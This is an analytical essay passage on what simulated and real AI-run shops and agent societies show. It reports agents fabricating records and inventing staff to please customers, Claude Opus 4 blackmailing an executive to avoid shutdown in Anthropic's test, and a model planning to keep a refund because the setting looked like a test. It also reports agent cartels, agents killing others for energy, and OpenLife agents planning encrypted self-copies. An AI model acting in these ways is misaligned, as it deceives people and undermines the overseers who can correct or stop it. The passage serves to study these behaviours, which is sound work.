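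Outsiders can also challenge what the agents write. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, replies to a draft post that three Village agents wrote partly in response to Claude Opus 4.6's decision not to repay a loan it received on a prediction market website.

The public records of the Village that people rely on can also be false. Tekofsky counts two rejections from Heifer, while Kozobarich mentions one and calls it "likely automated". The model-written timeline on AI Digest's website records "zero responses" from the charities. Someone who read only the timeline would conclude that the agents had received no reply they could misrepresent.

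## Direct comparisons of simulated and real settings

The agents that exaggerated Heifer's reply were writing to real charities. To find out whether they would have done the same in a closed world, researchers would need a simulated copy of the AI Village with the same models, memory files and tools. The closest available comparison is between simulated and real small shops run by agents. *AutoVend* (2026) describes simulated shops built by several groups, but Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has also run real ones.

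### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave a model $500 and an empty vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers with a search engine, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent to do the physical work. A run lasted at most 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. They ran each model five times.

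The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it could use a scratchpad, a store of named values and a database it could search by meaning, none of which had a size limit.

GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. The customers never wrote anything. Once a day, the program calculated how much they bought, roughly as

sales = base sales × price effect × day × month × weather × variety

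and added some random noise. The price effect depended on how far the agent's price was from a reference price. Under this formula a high price reduces sales, but no customer can ask for a discount.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of nine models, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218, but it made money in only three of its five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini reached $907, and the one human participant, who played for five hours, reached $844.

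Failed runs usually began with a mistake about a delivery. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the arrival date given in a supplier's email, but the goods came later that day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had cheated it and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay compensation.

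Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them, much as the Village's agents later ignored their own guides. Backlund and Petersson nevertheless doubt that memory limits caused the breakdowns, because most models stopped selling only after their context window had filled up, an average of 51 days later in Sonnet's case. This is good evidence that the length of the text was not the whole problem, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and an agent that never rereads its notes loses whatever the old one contained.

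### The shop in Anthropic's office

In the real counterpart, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could keep notes. Employees talked to it on Slack, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the refrigerator.

Part of this shop was also simulated. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. The customers were the new element, since they were real people who had their own opinions about prices.

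The shop Claudius ran lost money. According to Anthropic, employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly everyone qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

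On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security explained that someone had modified Claudius, as a joke, to believe it was human. This false record seems to have helped Claudius get back to work, whereas one in the AI Village kept four agents searching for days.

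### Failures the simulation had already shown

Vending-Bench came out in February 2025, a month before the blazer episode, and produced the same sequence: an agent came to believe in an event that did not happen, could not make sense of what followed, and wrote alarmed messages to an authority. Agents in the simulation also took notes without learning from them, as Claudius did with its discounts.

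The simulation could not have shown that agents give in to customers, because it used a formula in place of customers who could plead. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how costly this became once the company had seven real vending machines in the offices of technology firms. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Someone else copied an Andon Labs employee's name and profile on Slack and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The machines had sold over $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

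The real agents also told kinds of lies that the simulated customers never prompted. When one of Andon Labs' founders asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent made up a pricing team and, when pressed, named its four members. Andon Labs found that nearly all the deception it saw served to please a customer.

The company then built some of this experience into a second version of the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the results, the company added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The designers already knew that agents could mishandle refunds, so the same failure in Vending-Bench 2 is not evidence that the simulation predicted the problem.

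### Later shops

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, more machines and better tools. Claudius could now look up past dealings with customers, see what it had paid for each item, and set itself reminders. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to prompting Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. But the shop's customers also became easier to deal with as its software improved, because the employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters who got their own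 machine manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real San Francisco boutique managed by an agent called Luna. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000 to spend, hired two shop assistants and wrote a staff handbook. Luna also ordered far too many candles, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Early losses were about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

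The next table compares these shops with the simulations. Its description of the memory tools in Vending-Bench 2 comes from an unsigned online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and the score comes from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Setting | Model | Length | Memory tools | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best of nine) | Up to 2,000 messages | Scratchpad, named values, searchable database | $500 grew to $2,218 on average |
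| Office shop, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | Notes | Loss |
| Office shops, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Several months | Customer records, purchase costs, reminders | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra (leader in September 2026) | One simulated year | Notes, reminders | $500 grew to $15,515 on average |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Since April 2026 | Included a staff handbook it wrote | About $13,000 lost early on |

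### Differences other than reality

No two rows of the table use the same model, and the choice of model can greatly affect results even within one simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. He linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulation to 3.7 in the office could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of the real setting.

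The real business also has much higher fixed costs. Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, while the simulation charges a fee of $2 a day. A competent human manager might also lose money on that street. Luna estimated that the store would break even at about $500 a day. If that figure refers to sales, it looks optimistic, because rent and one assistant's wages for eight hours would leave only about $65 to pay for the goods.

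Demand is also more reliable in the simulation, where customers turn up every day and buy if the price is reasonable. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models devise and start real businesses, the ventures on display in December 2026 included a service for funeral programmes with two sales and a loss of $503, and others that had sold nothing. Starting a business is much harder than filling a machine in a busy place, and the simulated profits are little guide to how well models would do it. Those profits are also not very high by the simulation's own standard. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

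The real agents also had far more help. People restocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original premise as a business run with no human input. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its goal of making a profit could make it behave sensibly again. A human reviewer stopped one agent's email to MIT, which offered to license algorithms on behalf of a customer who was pretending to have a million dollars. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, a confused agent received only an automatic message to continue its mission. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how long a breakdown lasts in a supervised shop, though not how often one begins.

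Despite these differences, one failure has turned up in both settings for over a year: agents don't go back to what they have written. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance rules it had written itself. Simulated agents seem to have improved in this respect. Andon Labs, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, calls Opus 4.6 the first model it had seen go back to its own notes to check which suppliers were good. Luna ran on a different model, Sonnet 4.6, so it is unclear whether a real shop makes remembering harder or Luna was worse at it.

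### Agents among other agents

Most of these agents worked alone, so comparing them reveals little about friendships, laws or artifacts. The main exception on the simulated side is Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing machines at one location and can email each other. In one game, Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Three newer models played four games without colluding, although each deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The agents in the office shops had a common owner and no rivals, so their behavior doesn't show whether such cartels would form among real competitors.

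The office shops showed how agents behave as colleagues, which the original Vending-Bench, with one agent and a helper that only took instructions, had not. Claudius and its chief executive agent sometimes chatted all night and ended up congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs also saw agents elsewhere use more grandiose language with each other than with customers. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, one chief executive agent filled its notes and task list with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse, from which a later reader would have learned very little about the refunds.

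### When an agent thinks it is in a test

The same model with the same tools could behave differently in a simulated shop than in a real one if it suspected that the simulated shop was a test. Petersson describes a simulated run in which Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. That reasoning is sound for a simulated customer, but it makes the run a poor guide to how Fable would treat a real one.

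In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers prompted it to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was being evaluated.

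The gap is large, but it does not show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The researchers did not assign the beliefs. They sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written. Imagine 100 runs in which the model's belief has no influence on what it does, and it resorts to blackmail in 31. It might then describe the situation in whatever way suits its choice:

| | Says it is real | Says it is a test |
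|---|---|---|
| Blackmails | 28 | 3 |
| Does not | 22 | 47 |

The rates are 56 percent (28 of 50) and 6 percent (3 of 50), almost the same as Anthropic's. Suspicion and restraint may also share a cause, since a model that dwells on how convenient the evidence of the affair is may become both more suspicious and more restrained. A model can also be influenced by signs of a test that it never mentions.

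A better experiment would change only the model's belief about whether the setting is real. In his talk, Petersson showed a chart from an Anthropic system card, a document that accompanies a new model, which plots how openly models voice suspicion of a test against how badly they behave. The chart, as shown on the conference's page (AI Engineer, 2026), labels Claude Opus 4.8 "unsteered". This suggests that in other runs the researchers steered the model, which means altering its internal activations to strengthen or weaken a particular idea. Steering comes closer to this experiment than sorting runs by what the model wrote, although it may change more than the one belief. In summary, Petersson says only that models behave differently the more they recognize a simulation.

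An agent that recognizes a simulation may perform poorly as well as misbehave. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) relayed Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed such small orders that it never got wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt.

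Andon Labs' most promising answer is to begin in reality. It copies a real business with the agent's whole history, then continues the copy in simulation. Petersson says that this greatly reduces suspicion, especially in the first few turns. The company used it to study an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations, where a Gemini model had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song over 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Twenty-five refusals leave some room for doubt, because a model that played the song 11 percent of the time would still refuse every time with probability

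(1 − 0.11)^25 ≈ 0.05

These replays match a real setting more closely than the other simulations do, because the copied agents share the real agent's past. However, they do not measure the effect of suspecting that the listeners are simulated. Andon Labs could test this by running another 25 replays in which it tells the agent that they are.

During the talk, Petersson also asked a fresh copy of Luna's shop whether it was in a simulation. It replied, falsely, that it was running a very real store on Union Street. Petersson took this as a sign that the copy suspected nothing. That is plausible, but the copied history would have supported the same answer whatever else the model had noticed.

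Researchers comparing simulated and real settings must verify that the simulation is actually closed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation meant to be isolated had kept a shared message board and affected an outside company that July.

Smallville and Minecraft are extreme cases of the problem of whether agents believe their setting is real. Vending-Bench looks more like a real business, with invoices and the names of real wholesalers. Smallville's prompts described Isabella in the third person, and the model wrote what she would do, much as a novelist might. Nothing suggested that anyone would actually have to pay for her party. Project Sid's prompts were about Minecraft, a game that appears often in models' training text. An agent with a real mailbox, by contrast, receives messages from people who expect an answer. Researchers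 can't correct for this difference by assuming that agents always behave better, or always worse, in a simulation. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail less often when it said it was in a test, whereas Fable 5 treated the simulation as a reason to keep a customer's money.

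## The argument from closed simulations to agents with real accounts

The simulated and real shops reveal little about friendships, joint plans or laws. To predict whether agents with real accounts will have these, researchers mostly have to reason from the closed simulations:

1. An agent in a simulated town and an agent with a mailbox are the same kind of system, a language model that reads from and writes to a store outside itself.
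2. In the simulations, that store sustained relationships, plans and rules.
3. What the store contributed did not depend on the world being closed.
4. Therefore, agents with real accounts can sustain relationships, plans and rules too.

Masumori and colleagues make a similar argument when they introduce OpenLife, their project with six agents on the open internet. They cite Smallville and Project Sid as evidence that agents can sustain extended behaviour through memory, planning and social interaction. Since agents can now also reach online services and payment systems, they conclude that researchers can put an agent in the real world and have it work for its own survival.

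### Whether the agents are the same kind of system

The basic loop is the same, but the models, prompts and memory designs can differ, and all of these affect behaviour.

Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. Its age matters little for abilities but more for tendencies. A newer model can probably do whatever an older one did with its notes, but it is not necessarily friendlier or more willing to go to a party.

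In EconAgent, a simulated economy, each agent decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The original study reported that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, with a correlation of −0.62. Itkin rebuilt the simulation with simple formulas, and the correlation stayed negative across models. It was −0.67 with formulas fitted to one DeepSeek model's decisions, and −0.78 and −0.84 for related models. These prompts all asked the model to reason before deciding. Without that request, the first model's correlation either weakened to −0.43 or almost disappeared, at +0.04, depending on how the prompt described inflation.

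Agents with real accounts have assigned characters, just as simulated agents do. OpenLife's prompt, for example, describes its agents as artificial life. The objection that experimenters assigned the simulated agents their characters therefore applies to both kinds of agent, which differ in this respect only in what their prompts contain.

The difference in memory design is more serious. Smallville's program may fail to retrieve a stored invitation, while an agent in the AI Village may have deleted one when shortening its memory file. An argument about "the memory store" therefore applies only to designs that keep the relevant record and retrieve it when it is needed.

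*Conversable Complexity* sets a stricter standard for what counts as an agent. It requires a lasting memory, a shared collection of tools and skills that the agents can extend, and the ability to act unprompted or ignore a prompt. Smallville's residents would not qualify because they had no tools to extend. The Village's agents write scripts and publish them for one another. They can also build themselves new memory stores on GitHub, whereas Isabella could not change how her own memory worked.

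### What the stores sustained

The evidence for the second premise has several weaknesses. Experimenters supplied many of the starting facts and procedures, and language models scored some of the outcomes. Many results came from a single run, and the runs lasted between twenty minutes and about two weeks.

The evidence about relationships is the least vulnerable to these objections. Most of the acquaintances between agents in Smallville formed during the run, and Park and colleagues checked them against the agents' records.

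The case for plans is also fairly good. Nobody instructed Isabella's guests to come to her party, and news of it spread about as far in later runs by Choi and colleagues.

The argument is weakest for rules, because the experimenters' programs, rather than the agents' own memories, stored the constitutions. The simulations therefore support a narrower premise, that agents' memories preserved acquaintances and plans for a few days while the experimenters' programs preserved the rules. Agents with real accounts would need something else to preserve their rules, such as a shared document that every agent's program loads.

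A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how often to expect it. If something happens in the only run, its true probability could still be as low as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### The dispute over validation

Social scientists argued about these problems long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, simulated individuals follow rules and together produce patterns that nobody programmed directly. Critics complained that modellers invented the rules and could make a model fit almost any data. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that language models make the individuals look more realistic but the simulations even harder to check, because nobody can trace why a language model gave a particular answer.

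The journal version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, covers 35 studies, including Smallville and Project Sid. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether people found the agents believable. Some researchers had a language model do the judging, which the review criticizes as circular. Most of the studies relied on a single run. One person classified all 35, so a second reader might have reached slightly different counts.

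The review proposes that a test should, at minimum, address what the simulation is meant to explain, compare the results with human data or with experiments registered in advance, and cover several runs. According to the review, Project Sid falls short of the second requirement because it argues from a general similarity to human behaviour without a rigorous benchmark.

Repeating runs can be expensive. In the review's example, 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. At 100 tokens in and 100 tokens out per call, a run costs $5 with GPT-4.1 nano and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, would take 1,000 runs. At the review's own prices, these would cost $100,000 with GPT-4.1, not the half a million dollars it states. Half a million is a better estimate for agents with memories,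 because 100 tokens leave almost no room for retrieved records. With 2,000 tokens in and 100 tokens out per call, the 1,000 runs would cost $480,000.

For the question about accounts, researchers should replace the human data with records of real agents, such as the Village's transcripts.

Another of the review's objections also changes when agents have real accounts. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so a simulated society may reproduce a known pattern from the training text rather than through the agents' interactions. An agent with an account runs on a model trained on the same texts, but its behaviour would be real even if it came from them. The source still matters for the argument about stores. If agents act like good neighbours because the model was trained on many stories about small towns, their memories explain less of that behaviour.

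Simulated people also tend to be too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that measured variation found less of it among language model agents than among humans. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on the limits of social simulation, describes the models as acting like an "average persona". Agents with real accounts may be just as uniform, so this need not make a simulation of them inaccurate. But the people who write to them are not uniform, so getting on with 24 similar neighbours does not show that an agent can handle a difficult customer.

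Some critics say researchers should not make scientific claims from simulations until they have tested how robust their results are, as in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). Defenders accept much of the criticism but see simulations as an inexpensive way to run experiments. *Conversable Complexity* notes that researchers can edit an agent's memory and replay the run to see what changes. It also asks them to state which other systems a result should apply to, and to check that the result survives changes to incidental details of the program. The blog post *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025) warns that it is easy to overinterpret noise, but considers a rigorous method worth looking for because predicting people's behaviour is so valuable. Larooij and Törnberg themselves suggest that simulations may be most useful for trying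 out ideas at an early stage.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a two-stage procedure that could satisfy both sides. Researchers first check that a simulation replicates established experimental findings and only then use it to make new predictions. A simulation of agents with real accounts might first have to reproduce those agents' habit of ignoring their own notes, as the simulated shops already did.

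### Whether the store needs a closed world

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ruth, have become friends in a closed simulated town, and the researchers then give Ana a real email account. The program that searches her memory file treats a line about an email like any other line, so the file works as before and, to this extent, doesn't depend on the town being closed.

But the host of a closed town also does things besides running Ana's file. It guarantees Ruth's identity, keeps her available for another conversation, pays for every model call, and can restore yesterday's state if something goes wrong. On the open internet, Ruth may be a stranger who writes once, or somebody else may be using her name. Ana's operators may run out of money, or the email provider may close her account.

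OpenLife's agents met some of these problems. Besides the unsolicited email that one of them trusted, they came across a fraudulent marketplace for paid jobs. After one agent exposed the fraud, the group flagged the marketplace so that the others would not have to discover the fraud themselves. Encountering deception on the open internet gave the agents a reason to keep better records.

It can also make records last longer. If researchers shut down a town without saving it, Ana's notices disappear, but copies of a real email can remain after both Ana and her account are gone. Some services can do part of the host's job. GitHub can control who edits a project's rules, much as Emergence World's program accepted votes only at the town hall. Agents could not break such a rule even if they forgot it, although the company that runs the service could change or remove it.

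Openness therefore doesn't hinder Ana's private notes, and it may help the texts she sends out. It is a much bigger obstacle to a friendship, which also needs the other party to stay in touch, and to any law that only the host kept in force.

### Possibility, rate and form

How well the argument holds depends on which conclusion someone draws from it. The weakest is that agents with real accounts can sustain memory and shared artifacts at all. A stronger one is that they will do so about as often as simulated agents did, and the strongest is that they will do so in the same form.

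The premises support the weakest conclusion, at least for acquaintances and plans that last a few days. OpenLife now provides better and more direct evidence than simulations that agents with accounts can keep up lasting contact. During its twelve weeks, the agents settled into different social positions. Sami was addressed most often, liv addressed others most often, and nyx stayed on the edge of the group. Simulations remain useful for experiments that are difficult with real accounts, such as rerunning the same week without one agent's memory.

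The premises do not support a conclusion about rates. Party attendance in Smallville changed with the model and program, and a newspaper article reduced it to almost nothing. Some overall figures may still be easier to predict than others, and Itkin proposes a way to tell in advance which ones. Itkin replaces each agent with a simple formula, called a surrogate, and examines what information the agents react to.

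If all agents see the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual differences average out, and the surrogate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. If agents instead react to news within their own community, everyone in a community shares the same misperceptions, so adding members does not remove the error. When agents also have long memories, the surrogate must also track the past.

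Even private misperceptions do not always average out. Suppose that overestimating inflation changes an agent's decision less than underestimating it does. The average decision is then biased, however many agents there are. If *m* is the average effect of the misperceptions and *v* is the variance of that effect, adding agents stops helping much beyond

*N** = *v* / *m*²

For spending decisions in EconAgent, Itkin calculated an *N** of about 25,000, but for decisions about whether to work, it was only 29.

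Itkin made five predictions about each kind of decision. All five held for spending, but two failed for work, and Itkin later traced those failures to this bias. In a broader test, the three main predictions held in twelve of thirteen sets of answers from models by five companies. However, the evidence that Itkin made the predictions in advance is weak. Each prediction entered the project's public history together with its result, and Itkin acknowledges that the history cannot show which came first.

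Smallville belongs to the hardest class, in which agents react to acquaintances and remember a long past. An agent with a mailbox does the same. To predict how often a group of such agents would hold a successful party, researchers would need to know who writes to whom and how each agent's memory works. A real deployment will differ from Smallville in both.

Itkin also checks whether a measurement depends on the agents' behaviour at all, by replacing them with agents that decide at random. EconAgent had reported that unemployment and output moved in opposite directions, as they do in real economies, with a correlation of −0.92. Agents that tossed a coin to decide whether to work produced a correlation of −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. The same check would be useful for Project Sid's count of converts, which could never fall.

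The strongest conclusion, about form, has the least support. Smallville had a Valentine's party because Park and colleagues gave Isabella the idea, and Project Sid had a pasta religion because its researchers appointed priests. Agents with accounts may well spread other ideas by a similar mechanism, but we can't predict which ones from the premises.

### Behaviour that a simulation leaves no room for

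If simulated agents never did something, it is just as risky to conclude that agents with real accounts will not do it. No resident of Smallville copied its memory to another server or opened an account under a false name, but none had any way to do so. A simulation is evidence that agents avoid an action only if they could have taken it and had some reason to.

Masumori and colleagues apply this point to survival. They suggest that language model agents may already be disposed to preserve themselves and have mainly lacked an environment where they could act on that disposition. OpenLife was meant to provide one. Assessing this suggestion requires separating two kinds of persistence that look the same in a log.

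### Persistence that an agent seeks

In Smallville and Project Sid, the designers built persistence into the software. The program saved Isabella's records whether or not she had any use for them, and she did nothing to protect them. An agent seeks persistence if it acts to keep itself or its records in existence because doing so serves a goal. For example, an agent named Ana would be seeking persistence if she learned that her operators would delete her file on Wednesday and copied it because she had promised to feed Ruth's cat on Thursday. Evidence that programs can preserve memories does not show that agents would act to preserve their own.

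Masumori and Ikegami came closer to testing it in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In their version, language model agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from a food source. They could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They remembered only their notes from the last three steps. The standard prompt included these rules but no goal.

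To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or up to twice as long if it killed its neighbour at once. They repeated these trials with one added sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

In another experiment, the prompt instructed an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path either was safe or crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. The next table gives the results in percent.

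| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed the treasure instruction, safe path | Followed the treasure instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
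| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Before attacking, one agent messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have something like a survival instinct, which the models probably absorbed from human writing.

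Each condition seems to have had only six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the reported spreads also fit that number. GPT-4o's 83 percent would then mean five attacks in six trials. If the added sentence about a game had no effect, a difference as large as five attacks versus one would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model that attacks 39 percent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of not attacking in six trials. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

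A more basic objection is that the researchers built survival into the simulation. The prompt included the rules that agents would die without energy and could kill others to get it. Every turn, it also showed agents their remaining energy and a blank for the name of an agent to attack. With no other goal in the text, a model would naturally continue it as a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder words, but agents could still attack.

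The prompt alone does not explain the attacks, since all eight models received the same rules and five never attacked. The result matters for agents with accounts, which may see a shrinking budget in their prompts. It shows that signs of scarcity can lead some models to harm others, but not that these models would try to survive if nobody had mentioned death.

The treasure experiment gave agents a goal that could conflict with survival, but an agent that died on the way would also fail to collect the treasure. The models that always followed the instruction moved an average of 6.7 cells north through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that stopped at the edge of the poison may have been avoiding a pointless death rather than putting its survival before its task.

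To separate these explanations, researchers could vary whether survival helps the agent achieve its goal. In one version, only the agent could finish the task. In another, a second agent would finish it just as well, and in a third, the task would succeed only if the first agent shut down. An agent that protected itself only in the first version would be doing so to achieve its goal. One that protected itself in all three would have a more general tendency to do so. To show whether agents protect their records, the experiment would also need to give them a memory longer than three steps.

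OpenLife's agents had longer memories and made plans to protect them. They devised an "Escape Pod" procedure, in which the group would have to agree that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. This is closer to Ana copying her file than anything that happened in Smallville. But here, too, the researchers had made survival part of the setup, by removing an instruction against self-preservation and making an empty budget count as death.

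The agents were not very good at surviving, either. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that can competently solve a problem it is given is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival. They also report not having seen the agents pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to escape containment. The researchers do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, because people controlled the agents' resources, monitored them and could stop any of them.
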